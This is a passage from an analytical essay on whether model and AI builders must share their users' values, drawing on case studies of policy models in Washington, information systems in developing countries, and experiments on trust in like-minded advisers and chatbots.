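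One of Drake's projects shows how a good match between the values of a model's makers and users can harm other people. Students at an American university spent months working out the most economical routes for a city's street sweepers, assuming that the city wanted clean streets. But students looking for cheap housing were putting pressure on a blue-collar neighbourhood, and the mayor wanted to make it unattractive to them without annoying the residents, who voted for the mayor. For the mayor, the ideal plan would send the sweepers up and down the busiest streets, where residents would see them, with the brushes raised much of the time so that the streets didn't get too clean.

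By Drake's measure, the project needed modellers who understood the mayor's aims and were willing to serve them. A closer match between modellers and client would have made the model more useful to the client, but it would also have left the streets dirtier for the residents and made it harder for other students to find somewhere to live.

### Faithful to whose values?

Richard Mason called the modeller's duties to reality and to the client's values "covenants". A modeller can keep the second covenant, and so achieve a good match, without sharing the client's values, much as a translator can faithfully render a speech they disagree with. The modeller needs to understand accurately what the client wants and be disciplined enough not to substitute something else.

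Sources differ on who is owed this fidelity. *A Covenant with Transparency* says it is the client. Tuana (2015), in *Coupled Ethical-Epistemic Analysis in Teaching Ethics*, describes the same covenant as being with the model's intended users, and the modellers whom Bednar and colleagues cite also spoke of users' values. The difference does not matter when the client and the user want the same thing. In Rosemary's case they may not, and a system faithful to an employer who wants high returns could be unfaithful to a manager who wants to protect pensions.

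Neither reading requires fidelity to the people affected. *Ethical considerations when planning, implementing and releasing health economic model software* (2024) treats a mismatch between developers' values and those of the population affected by decisions based on their models as a significant ethical risk. Modellers could extend the covenant to cover these people, but then the street-sweeping team could not have been faithful to both the mayor and the students whom the mayor wanted to keep out.

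### Seeing values instead of sharing them

Fleischmann and Wallace add a third covenant, with transparency. It would let clients and users check whether modellers have kept the first two, and notice when a model is malfunctioning. They suggest that modellers provide transparency by documenting the model in plain English, stating its assumptions about facts and values in a form that people can test, and letting users inspect its parts.

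With a transparent system, Rosemary could see how it arrived at the 90%. Perhaps she would find that it uses a forecast extra return of 3.6% and $\gamma = 1$. If she accepts the forecast but thinks that $\gamma = 4$ suits pensioners better, the formula gives 22.5% in stocks. Transparency would then let her use the system's forecast even though she disagrees with the attitude to risk built into it.

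However, she has to be able to change $\gamma$ as well as see it. If she can see the number but not change it, she learns only that the system is unsuitable, which at least gives her an argument to take to her employer but still leaves her choosing between following the system and overruling it. Fish and Stark likewise distinguish making a model's moral consequences visible from dealing with the conflicts that remain afterwards. The 2024 proposal on health economic software notes that the choice of software platform affects how easily other people can amend a model to reflect different value judgements. It also acknowledges that commercial packages have the advantage of often requiring little or no programming skill. Fleischmann and Wallace warn that this kind of convenience can work against transparency, because more people end up using programs whose workings they don't know.

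Complicated models are harder to make transparent. Modellers at the corporate laboratory thought users needed an overview of a model's logic but not the details. An overview is probably enough for many purposes, and no one could evaluate all 940 parameters of CovidSim. But the third town's flood warning depended on the choice of a river-flow formula, which an overview would probably have left out. Transparency would help that town only if somebody had already worked out which details mattered to it.

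It also assumes that people know their own values well enough to compare them with a model's. Tuana supports the third covenant but points out that users and modellers aren't always aware of the values at stake. Her example is a debate among climate scientists over whether data on melting ice sheets were solid enough to include in projections of sea level. Leaving the data out risked underreporting how far the sea would rise, so what looked like a technical question about standards of evidence also mattered to anyone deciding how high to build a sea wall. An official might read in the documentation that data were excluded and not realise that this affected how much risk the town was taking. Tuana therefore recommends structured interviews with users and modellers to bring out their values.

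Even when people see that their values conflict, they don't necessarily resolve the conflict. *Values and argumentation in collaborative design* followed four groups of four people as they designed sustainable neighbourhoods. Nobody conceded on a value during the meetings. Participants tried to turn the conflict into one about facts or changed the subject, though they also looked for compromises on the designs. *Value conflict, convergence and evolution*, which studied specialists and users designing a learning application together, is somewhat more encouraging. It found both conflict and convergence between designers and users, and some values changed along the way. In both studies, the people concerned took part in the design. Rosemary received a finished product, so transparency could show her that she disagreed with its makers but would give her no chance to work it out with them.

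Letting Rosemary inspect and adjust the system only changes who decides for the pensioners. She might set $\gamma$ based on what they can afford to lose, or on what her employer would forgive. To tell which, the pensioners would need to see the setting and her reasons for it. They would also need some way to object.

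## What counts as success for a model

Rosemary's employer could call the expert system a success because she consults it every week. A statistician would compare its forecasts with actual share prices. Rosemary would ask whether it helps her manage a pension fund, and the pensioners would ask whether it had left them better off. These are four kinds of success: use, accuracy, fitness for purpose, and benefit to the people affected. Shared values might be necessary for one kind but irrelevant to another.

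### How the four come apart

A model can be widely used and still be inaccurate. Many hospitals run the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside test in which the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

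Other models go unused, however good they are. Liu and colleagues also describe a large pilot study that gave randomly selected caseworkers access to a tool for choosing the employment programme that would help each jobseeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions. Liu and colleagues point out that front-line staff may ignore a tool when they disagree with its goals. But staff may also ignore it because it is slow or because they trust their own experience more.

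Accuracy doesn't guarantee benefit either, because a correct warning helps only if somebody can act on it. Wisconsin's schools use a system that flags pupils at risk of dropping out, and an observational study suggested that it did little or nothing to help them succeed. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that an advising programme based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the advisers and the data together, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the predictions.

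Some accurate predictions do harm because people react to them. Suppose teachers see a forecast that a pupil will drop out with probability $p$, and the true probability then becomes $f(p)$. The forecast is accurate if $f(p) = p$. Teachers who see 10% might stay patient, making the true probability 10%, while teachers who see 60% might give up on the pupil, making it 60%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the pupil is far better off with the 10% forecast. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however much the predictions influence them, and shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

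### Which kinds could require shared values?

Of the four criteria, accuracy is the least likely to depend on shared values. People who disagree about politics can check the same flood forecast against what the river did, and a builder can make accurate predictions for users whose values they detest.

An accuracy score usually counts every mistake equally, but the people affected may not. Suppose a program makes a prediction about each of 100 people, 10 of whom care ten times as much as the rest about getting a correct one. Each correct prediction earns one point for welfare, or ten if it is about one of those 10 people. A program that is right about all of the other 90 but wrong about those 10 has 90% accuracy and earns 90 points. One that is right about 80 of the 90 and 8 of the 10 has only 88% accuracy but earns 160 points. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026)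 found a similar trade-off in a simulation with real income data, where welfare rose substantially while accuracy fell relatively little. So people can agree on how accurate two models are and still have reason to disagree about which is better.

Whether a model is fit for purpose depends on the user. Winsberg and Harvard compare models to subway maps, which distort distances and straighten curves in ways passengers don't mind. But a map that showed two nearby stations as a single dot would be bad, because passengers would expect to change lines there without leaving the system. The designer has to know what passengers are trying to do, but doesn't have to share their goals.

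Sometimes the user's purpose includes a trade-off. A flood warning with a threshold of 0.25 is unfit for a town that thinks a missed flood is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. The values in the model then have to match the user's, even if the modeller's own values differ. *Computational modelling for decision-making*, by Calder, Craig and colleagues, recommends that commissioners, developers, users and reviewers work closely together and understand the different purposes a model can have. People can follow this advice without agreeing with one another.

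Benefit has the strongest link to values, because what counts as a benefit depends on what people want. In 2017 New Jersey began giving judges a computed risk score for defendants awaiting trial, and its jails have since held far fewer people before their trials. Liu and colleagues caution that risk scores often arrive along with other reforms, so it is hard to say how much of such a fall is due to the scores. People who think American courts jail too many people who haven't been convicted will see a large benefit, while those worried mainly about crime will want to know what defendants did after their release. But the values that matter here are those of the defendants, not those of the judges who use the score.

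The remaining criterion for success is use. The fullest evidence on whether people will use a model whose values they don't share comes from Washington in the 1970s and early 1980s.

### The puzzle of BAFPLAN

King and Kraemer (1992), in *Models, Facts, and the Policy Process*, trace their research to a question from a West German national laboratory in 1977. The laboratory had been building models for the federal ministries, with dismal results. Even its technically best model, BAFPLAN, which predicted how many students would use the national financial aid program, won only lukewarm acceptance. Yet American agencies routinely used models of much the same design, which the Germans doubted were any better than their own. The Germans suspected that the Americans had found a better way to introduce models into government, and they wanted to know what it was.

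King and Kraemer, at the University of California, Irvine, studied the success of computer models from 1978 to 1981. *Computer-Based Models for Policy Making* (Kraemer and King, 1986) describes the project's two main case studies. One concerned a model of the whole American economy that Data Resources, Incorporated (DRI) sold to government and business. It was then the most widely used modelling system in the federal government. The other concerned two closely related models, TRIM and MATH, which calculated the effects of welfare programmes on individual households. TRIM came from the Urban Institute, a research organisation. Some of the people who had worked on it moved to a consulting firm, Mathematica Policy Research, and built MATH there. The researchers chose to study both models because the two organisations marketed and supported them very differently.

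The researchers began by interviewing the people who had developed and installed each model, and asked them who used it. The users then named policymakers and analysts to talk to, and the researchers added outsiders who knew the models well, mostly academics and former members of modelling groups. This method, called snowball sampling, is a good way to find informed people in a small community, but it was less likely to reach someone who had tried a model once and given up on it.

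The researchers counted a model as successful if people used it, and they distinguished two kinds of use. In policy use, people used the model to improve the information behind a decision. Political use meant using it for partisan ends, such as delaying a decision, confusing a debate or justifying a choice already made. This definition of success is odd because it includes models that helped officials confuse a debate, but it separates whether a model was used from whether it was accurate or beneficial.

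Accuracy had little to do with whether the economic models succeeded. Their failure to predict the upheaval in energy prices in the early 1970s was well publicised, but customers didn't abandon them in large numbers or make a concerted effort to find out how accurate each one was. Agencies rarely cared enough about accuracy to pay for a thorough assessment. Part of the reason, though, was the problem Perdomo describes, that a forecast can change what people do, which makes it hard to tell a bad model from a forecast that altered the outcome.

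The agencies wanted numbers. When enrolment in Food Stamps, a programme that helps poor Americans buy food, rose sharply in 1974 and 1975, critics in the press, Congress and the White House budget office used figures to attack the programme. The agency that ran it had no equally detailed figures with which to respond, so it paid for a Food Stamp component for MATH. Jodie Allen, an official at the Department of Labor, explained that "some numbers beat no numbers every time."

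King and Kraemer told the Germans, who had expected to hear about technique, that American models had succeeded largely in spite of their characteristics and of the plans for introducing them. They gave the sellers some credit. DRI made its system easy to use, for example, while an agency needed about two years to train people to run MATH by themselves. But they concluded that good products and marketing only made it possible for agencies to adopt models. Whether agencies did so depended on how badly officials and politicians wanted what the models produced.

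### Officials who rejected a model's outlook

Several findings support the claim about shared values. Analysts and policymakers would reject a model, or try to discredit it, if they strongly believed that it reflected an economic theory or political outlook different from their own. In 1976, when the Agriculture Committee of the House of Representatives had to analyse proposals for changing Food Stamps, conservatives on the committee said that the MATH model had a liberal bias. The committee built a simple forecasting model of its own to avoid a fight about it.

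It isn't clear that the conservatives were right about MATH. The committee avoided it because of a suspected bias and the risk of a quarrel, not because anyone had shown that the model's values conflicted with the members'. If that is typical, a builder could share its users' values and still lose those users because they believed it didn't. Experiments on trust in AI can vary perceived and actual agreement separately, which interviews in Washington could not do.

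Five years later, President Reagan's administration took office with a new tax and budget programme based on supply-side economics, which emphasises the effect of tax cuts on production. The established models relied on Keynesian economics, which emphasises total spending. Administration analysts promoted a rival based on supply-side economics, the Claremont model.

These cases mix values with beliefs about facts. Supply-siders and Keynesians disagreed about how large the government should be, but also about how the economy responds to a tax cut, which is an empirical question. According to the interviews, officials rejected models whose "views" they did not share, and a view can be a value or a belief about facts. Rosemary had the same difficulty with her 90%.

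### Models that opponents shared

The Treasury's model of personal income tax started from a sample of 50,000 tax returns. It "aged" the sample by adjusting incomes, exemptions and deductions to fit population projections, then applied a proposed tax change to the result. In 1980 the Treasury ran the model nearly 1,500 times, or about six times every working day. Most of the requests came from members of the administration or Congress, of "every political stripe", who wanted to change the tax laws. A politician who ran a bill through the model could find out in private that a new tax would cost more to collect than it would raise.

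A defender of the claim could fairly reply to this example that politicians of both parties agreed on what mattered for the task, since they all wanted to know how much a tax would raise, just as the smuggler and the coastguard both want accurate tide predictions. Kraemer and King themselves observe that models tied to a single programme, like this one, were often shielded from political conflict.

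That answer doesn't work for the agencies that ran their rivals' models. The Congressional Budget Office, which provides Congress with its own budget analysis, adopted MATH and TRIM partly because the Department of Health and Human Services was using them. In 1977 it ran another of the department's models on the administration's welfare reform plan, to check the department's estimates by the department's own method rather than take its word for them. Kraemer and King call this "accountability modeling".

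The Reagan administration ended up in a similar position. King and Kraemer report that economists on both sides soon discredited the Claremont model as incomplete and naive. Meanwhile, the administration's opponents kept using the established models to produce results that seemed to show its policies would be disastrous. The conservatives found that they needed copies of those models to anticipate attacks, and the models stayed in place throughout the executive branch, even though the administration had good reason to reject the outlook built into them.

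Other kinds of research are less likely to survive a change of government. Potter (2025) found in *Buying Evidence?* that new American administrations are more likely to discontinue research projects begun under their predecessors. A new administration can cancel a study that nobody else relies on without giving its opponents an advantage. But if it abandons a model that Congress still uses, it can't answer Congress's figures.

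The most surprising finding is that some potential users who wanted to use a model reputed to favor their side often decided against it, because they expected their opponents to discredit any result it produced. They needed numbers they could defend against people with different values.

### Weapons and common ground

King and Kraemer explain all this by describing models as weapons. Politicians and agencies used them in fights over policy, credit and money, and the models that worked best in those fights became the most widely used. Once one side had a model, its competitors had a strong incentive to get one too.

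They think the arms race did some good, though it sounds like a poor way to govern. A modeller has to write down what goes into a model, what stays out and how much each thing counts, so opponents can find the bias and argue about it. Tampering with a model to get a convenient answer is also risky, because it usually produces wild results elsewhere and opponents with a copy can expose the trick. Models are better at showing that a proposal would turn out badly than at showing what to do instead. A model can therefore give people with opposed values something definite to negotiate over, if they all have access to it.

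King and Kraemer also advise modellers to join debates on the side they believe in, and to make sure that legitimate positions lacking modelling support get some. Modellers would then often share values with the people they work for, but their models would still succeed because people who reject those values study the models, copy them and build others in reply. King and Kraemer think that one group of modellers serving all sides would always be in a precarious position. This prediction is discouraging for UrbanSim, whose designers wanted opposing sides in planning disputes to use the same simulation. But King and Kraemer's own research suggests the prediction is too strong, at least for narrow tasks, because a single model, the Treasury's tax model, served all sides for over a decade.

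The two accounts of the study also differ in emphasis. The 1992 paper says that agencies used the models because they were effective weapons. The 1986 paper adds that blatant political use can make a model famous, but the model won't stay in use unless it proves its value in forecasting and simulation. That claim is hard to reconcile with how little the agencies checked the forecasts. Perhaps the users judged practical value loosely, by whether the results looked sensible and held up in argument.

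A model can be accurate and used by everyone, yet make little difference to a decision. The Treasury's model correctly forecast that Reagan's tax legislation would reduce revenue, with serious consequences for the deficit. Both parties wanted credit for tax reform, and Congress passed the legislation anyway.

### Why the German models failed

King and Kraemer replied that the laboratory had been looking in the wrong place. West German politics was as pluralistic as American politics, but a few independent bodies, chiefly the central bank and the federal statistics office, controlled the technical side of policymaking. Both wanted to keep that control and to keep their models out of political fights. If they backed the losing side, they might lose powerful supporters and damage confidence in the models. So models seldom reached the debates where politicians might have found them useful.

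This explanation works even if the makers of BAFPLAN and the ministries had the same values. If anything, it suggests that their agreement was part of the problem. The statistics office owed its position to a long tradition of treating technical expertise as non-political, and the more widely Germans shared that ideal, the less likely anybody was to use a model as a political weapon.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. King and Kraemer formally studied only successful models, though they also looked at BAFPLAN in some detail. A researcher who examines only successes can't tell which of their features the failures lacked. West Germany and the United States also differed in many ways besides the independence of their statisticians, so comparing the two countries can't isolate the effect of that independence.

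### What Washington does to the claim

If success means use, the American cases are strong evidence that shared values are not necessary. The Budget Office and the Reagan administration used models whose outlook they distrusted or opposed. Even if all sides valued credible numbers, that shared value would not explain the models' success, because it would have led us to expect BAFPLAN to succeed too.

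The argument about AI relies on a weaker premise, that users must share *or accept* a model's values, and it treated users as accepting those values if they were willing to keep using the model when other tools were available. The Budget Office passes that test because it kept running the department's models even though it had others. But it ran them to find the department's mistakes. A better test would be whether users are willing to base their own decisions on a model's output. By that test, the Budget Office's checks show that it used the department's models without accepting their values.

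Shared values are also not sufficient for a model to succeed, because people chose not to use some models whose values they shared. The evidence for the weaker claim, that shared values help, is mixed. A model's reputation for bias put off some users who didn't share the bias, as the claim predicts, but also some who did. A model with a reputation for neutrality might have kept both groups.

Washington was unusual, however, because its agencies had their own analysts, could afford rival models and knew who their opponents were. One agency spent about a million dollars on computer time for a single model in a year. A patient or jobseeker who distrusts a model can't commission another one to dispute its results.

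### Systems moved to other countries

The American officials were at least using American models. Richard Heeks, who studies information technology in developing countries, asks what happens when designers and users work in different societies, and counts success in another way. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* quotes an estimate that Heeks made in 2003 for computer projects in the governments of developing countries:

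| Outcome | Meaning | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Total failure | Nobody ever put the system into operation, or people abandoned it at once | 35% |
| Partial failure | The system missed its major goals, had significant undesirable effects, or both | 50% |
| Success | Most groups with a stake in the system achieved their major goals, without significant undesirable effects | 15% |

This definition of success is closer to benefit than to use. If a ministry ran a system every day and it harmed most citizens, the system would be a success by the measure used in Washington but a partial failure by Heeks's. Heeks's definition still doesn't require that everyone affected benefits, because "most groups" can do well while one group suffers.

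Heeks, in *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, attributes the failures to a gap between design and reality. Every design contains assumptions about the place where people will use it, and the further those assumptions are from the truth, the more likely the system is to fail. Heeks compares the two on seven dimensions: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management, and other resources such as time and money. Suppose a company designs a records system for a clinic, assuming that the manager wants to cut waiting times. If the manager mainly wants to satisfy the health ministry, there is a gap in objectives and values. If the electricity fails every afternoon, there is a gap in technology, and the system may fail even though everyone wants the same thing from it.

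Heeks identifies three situations where large gaps are likely: when a design moves from one country to another, when a system moves from private business to government, and when a workplace that runs on personal relationships and politics adopts a "hard" design, which assumes that organisations run on formal rules and rational decisions. The last two can happen within one country, so some of the trouble that people blame on differences between societies may come from differences between workplaces in the same society.

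Local people can also close a gap after the system arrives. Heeks calls this improvisation. They change the design to suit local conditions, change local conditions to suit the design, or do both. For example, the clinic's staff might add the ministry's reports to the records system. The original designers would not need to share the manager's priorities, or even know about them, as long as they had left the system open to changes. This seriously challenges the view that builders and users must share values from the start, and it matters for AI systems that people adapt abroad.

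The percentages are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. Rediff's *85% e-gov plans have failed* (2004) attributes the same three figures to the World Bank and reports that Robert Schware, a Bank official, gave them at a seminar in Bangalore. Since they match Heeks's exactly, they are more likely to be the same estimate repeated than an independent confirmation. Schware added that the statistics on failed projects in the United States and Europe were equally sad. If so, the high failure rate in developing countries doesn't by itself show that crossing a border caused the failures.

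The theory of gaps has a different weakness. Anyone who checks a failed project against seven broad dimensions will probably find a mismatch on one of them, and might find one in a successful project too. A fair test would score the gaps before each system went into service and then see which systems failed. The teaching questions that accompany Heeks's paper include whether the seven dimensions are "necessary and sufficient" to explain what happens, and objectives and values alone surely are not.

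Later research supports a weaker conclusion. In *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects*, Nzuza and Siebörger (2025) reviewed 20 articles on digital projects meant to boost the economies of poorer countries. They concluded that understanding the local context does not guarantee success, but that lacking it makes failure more likely. They define success as achieving a project's stated goals, and note that what people count as success depends on their priorities. Their finding, like Drake's on clear roles, concerns understanding rather than agreement. They also identify other causes of failure, including poor planning, dependence on outside resources and harmful power dynamics, which can make a project fail even when the people involved agree.

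A system that doesn't do what its designers wanted will disappoint even users who share all of their aims. Masiero (2012), in *Design-intentionality gaps*, argues that Heeks's theory works when the intended users don't use a system, but not when a system fails to meet the expectations of a group with a stake in it. For those cases, Masiero proposes looking at the gap between the system and its designers' objectives. The example is a system that computerised the delivery of ration cards in the Indian state of Kerala.

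## Whether shared values make people trust and use a model

The conservatives on the House Agriculture Committee avoided the MATH model because they thought it had a liberal bias. Their reaction fits a simple explanation of how shared values might help a model succeed, in which people trust those whose values seem similar to their own and use what they trust. Both steps can fail. Someone may say they trust a chatbot and then ignore its advice, or distrust a program and follow it anyway. People also react to the values they think an adviser has, which may not be its actual values.

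### The value-similarity theory of trust

The explanation comes from research on public reactions to risky technologies. Hardly anyone can check whether a nuclear waste store is safe, so people have to decide whether to trust the agency in charge of it. The psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed that people decide by judging whether the agency shares their salient values, the ones that seem important in that situation. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, asked students in Zurich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers fitted a model in which shared values produce trust, and trust makes a technology seem more beneficial and less risky.

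Earle and Cvetkovich measured similarity with six seven-point scales. People rate how similar an organisation's values, goals, views, direction, actions and way of thinking are to their own. The scales record only perceived similarity, so someone can give an organisation the highest score without being able to name any of its values.

According to Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, these scores correlated at 0.66 and 0.68 with people's stated trust in a nuclear waste agency in two early surveys. Those correlations are high for a survey, but "it supports my views" and "I trust it" mean nearly the same thing, and people who like an agency will probably agree with both. Trust may also lead people to see shared values, rather than the other way round. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, compare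 the theory with a rival on which trust follows from attitudes people already hold. On that view, somebody who dislikes genetically modified food distrusts whoever regulates it, and may then conclude that the regulator has the wrong values. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, concedes that most of the studies are surveys, which reveal little about causes.

Twyman and colleagues ran an experiment to test a later version of the theory, which describes two separate routes to cooperation. In this version, people trust an adviser's motives if the adviser's values seem similar to their own, and they trust the adviser's competence if past advice was good.

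The researchers asked 152 students in London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and taking ecstasy. Each student got advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures typically missed the true risk by about 5%, the other's by about 20%. Beforehand, the students had agreed or disagreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". They then read that one adviser had given the same answers as they had and the other the opposite answers. The students learned the true risk after each estimate for 16 activities, but not for another 16.

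In the second half, the students relied more on the better adviser, and still more if that adviser also shared their values. The two effects were additive. Similarity raised both stated trust and actual use of the advice, which makes this the clearest evidence that the mechanism exists. But the correlation between perceived similarity and stated trust was only 0.25 to 0.30, less than half what the surveys had found.

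The result is not entirely good news for the theory, because opinions about money have nothing to do with how many people die hang-gliding. Neither adviser was biased, so a like-minded one was no more likely to be right. Suppose a student wants to combine the two figures with the smallest typical error. If the advisers' errors are independent, the better one should get a share of the weight equal to

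$$w = \frac{0.20^2}{0.05^2 + 0.20^2} \approx 0.94.$$

On a scale where 0.5 means equal reliance on both advisers and 1 means complete reliance on the better one, the students averaged about 0.6. They were already giving the worse adviser too much weight. Agreeing with that adviser about money and the environment led them to give the advice even more weight, which made their estimates worse.

### Scientists who state their values

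To be transparent, modellers would have to disclose their values, and some philosophers think this would make people trust them less. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Values in environmental research* with a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, who gives a talk on bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics. The 494 American participants read a version of the last slide, which concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. Some versions also stated that economic growth should be a top national priority, some that public health should be, and some mentioned no values. The participants had already said which of these two priorities they would put first.

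They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted Spence to do things like report all sides of the research fairly. The table shows the change in trust compared with a Spence who stated no values. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from chance.

| Whose values | Conclusion fits Spence's stated value | Conclusion goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Both put growth first | −1.01 | +0.10* |
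| Both put health first | −0.92 | −0.19* |
| Spence growth, participant health | −1.64 | −0.67 |
| Spence health, participant growth | −0.42* | −0.47* |

No group trusted Spence significantly more after learning Spence's values, not even the groups that shared them. As the theory would predict, trust fell most among participants who put health first when Spence put growth first and declared BPA harmless. But trust also fell by about a point among people who shared Spence's values when the conclusion suited those values. They seem to have suspected bias even when it favoured their own side. In a second experiment, with 482 people, Spence recommended a policy instead of reporting a finding, and stating a shared value no longer clearly reduced trust. Perhaps people expect a recommendation, unlike a finding, to reflect values.

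Other researchers repeated the first experiment in October 2021 with 988 American adults, and most of the pattern disappeared. Stating values lowered trust by only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. Participants who shared Spence's value rated Spence 0.47 points higher than those who didn't, but the gap shrank to 0.11 when the researchers controlled for which value Spence had stated.

The effect of a popular value is easy to mistake for the effect of a shared one. Suppose 80 of 100 participants put health first and the other 20 put growth first, and everyone gives a health-minded scientist 5 points and a growth-minded one 4, regardless of their own values. Half of each group meets each scientist. Of the 50 people who share their scientist's value, 40 give 5 points and 10 give 4, an average of 4.8. Of the other 50, 40 give 4 points and 10 give 5, an average of 4.2. Sharing a value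 appears to add 0.6 points, although it has no effect on anyone's rating.

When the replicators analysed the 2017 data the same way as their own, they found no clear effect of shared values there either. Their own estimate is still consistent with an effect of up to about 0.37 points, so a modest effect may exist. They also forgot to ask participants about their values at first and had to ask months later, after some had dropped out.

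In both studies, participants trusted Spence about a point more for concluding that BPA was harmful, a larger effect than that of sharing Spence's values. In the replication, they also trusted a health-minded Spence about 0.6 points more than a growth-minded one. People may want an adviser whose values suit the job, whether or not they share those values. For example, a pensioner who enjoys gambling can still want a cautious fund manager. Twyman and colleagues mention the possibility that people compare an adviser with an ideal, such as honesty, rather than with themselves. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, a study of a scientist who explains why they develop medical AI, is consistent with this. Of the traits it measured, only the scientist's perceived benevolence was associated with readers identifying with the scientist.

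### Chatbots that agree with their users

Unlike a scientist disclosing a single set of values, a company can give each user a chatbot with different ones. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) tried an early version of this in *More Similar Values, More Trust?* Their 89 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, filled in a standard questionnaire that ranks ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then imagined rescuing a hostage with the help of five artificial agents. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. The first agent's advice also appealed to the participant's two highest-ranked values, the second agent's to the next two, and so on down to the lowest.

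The manipulation failed. Participants thought the second and third agents were more like them than the first, which the researchers had designed to be the most similar. One explanation is that self-direction and universalism, which often ranked highest, matter less in a hostage rescue than security does. Another is that participants saw different values in the advice than the researchers had built into it.

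So Mehrotra and colleagues could report only that participants who saw an agent as similar to themselves also tended to trust it. Perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. As in the surveys, people who liked an agent's advice may have rated the agent highly on everything. The failure also suggests that a company that matches a chatbot to a user's answers on a general questionnaire may not produce one that the user sees as like-minded.

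Opinions are easier to match. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as higher taxes on the rich or the value of space exploration, with GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers randomly instructed it to argue for or against, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants trusted it more when it took their side, and also found it warmer and more competent. Stated trust was 0.22 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of agreement, a real but fairly small effect.

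People do not always trust a chatbot more when its personality resembles theirs. Introverts trusted an introverted chatbot less than extroverts did, possibly because neither the user nor the chatbot kept the conversation going.

Participants also rated the agreeing chatbot as more persuasive, but the disagreeing one changed their opinions more. Part of this may be a statistical artefact. Someone whose first answers happened to be unusually hostile to space exploration will tend to give milder answers the second time, whatever the chatbot argues. If the chatbot argued for space exploration, that change looks like persuasion. Still, the result is a reason not to measure an AI's influence by what people report about it.

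An opinion is not a value, however. Two people can both oppose a tax on the rich, one because it seems unfair and the other because it would raise little money. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two kinds of agreement. They gave 121 people in the United States and the UK a shorter version of the values questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one, a close friend's birthday party clashes with preparing a presentation for work. For a participant who puts benevolence above achievement, the replies went roughly like this:

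- **Same decision, same reasons.** Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- **Same decision, different reasons.** Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- **Different decision, same reasons.** Stay at home, because looking after a friendship also means not overextending yourself.

When asked which adviser they would consult about such a dilemma, participants chose the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. The third adviser argued from participants' values against the decision those values seemed to favour. Park and colleagues suggest that people may go to an adviser partly to hear an alternative, as long as it is based on something they care about.

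That reading is uncertain because the study didn't measure what participants themselves would do. Their decisions were inferred from the questionnaire. Someone who cares a great deal about friends may still have wanted to stay at home, and the third adviser would then have given them the answer they hoped for, with a reason that made it sound kind. The study also had no adviser that differed on both the decision and the reasons, so it doesn't show how strongly people avoid an adviser that shares nothing with them.

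### From trust to use

People can choose an adviser without committing to follow its advice. Park and colleagues then offered participants the same three advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates, and this time let them refuse all three. Participants refused 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. They no longer preferred the adviser with the different decision, but they did not clearly prefer either of the others.

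People with strong values were more reluctant than others to use an adviser built to match them, although they should have been keener if similarity led to use. When the adviser would draft a message, the third of participants with the weakest preferences between the competing values refused its help 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the third with the strongest. These choices were hypothetical, and the participants could not see what the advisers would do in the new tasks. But the results suggest that people who care a lot about something may want to handle it themselves, even when an AI seems to share their concern.

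In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) measured people's reliance on an AI by the share of their finished text that came from it. The 76 American and 73 Indian participants each wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, suggested the next few words. One group saw nothing about the AI's values. Before writing, a second group saw a chart of the AI's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The questions covered topics such as the importance of family, work and religion. A third group answered the same questions before seeing the chart, and people in a fourth saw their own answers next to the AI's.

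The AI supplied 36% of the text when people saw no chart and 24% when they saw only the chart. The other two groups also relied on the AI somewhat less than the group with no chart, but those differences could have been chance. If people used an AI according to how similar its values were to theirs, the group that could compare the two directly should have reacted most, but it did not. Gao and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person, or that a bar chart may have made people's values look too simple to be worth attention.

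Among the participants who saw a chart, those whose answers differed more from the AI's relied on it less, mainly because of differences over social values. But participants' values weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them might explain this.

The chart also had little connection to the AI's suggestions, most of which were neutral on the 15 questions, so participants were reacting to a description of the AI's values rather than to values expressed in its text. The main result is less certain than it looks because the statistical test appears to treat each person's two texts as independent, even though someone who relies on the AI for one will probably rely on it for the other.

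### When similarity is a good reason to trust

The London students had no good reason to prefer a like-minded adviser, but Rosemary's pensioners would be sensible to prefer a manager who dislikes risk as much as they do. Similar values are useful when the advice depends on a trade-off and the user can't inspect how the adviser made it. They aren't evidence of whether the adviser's facts are right.

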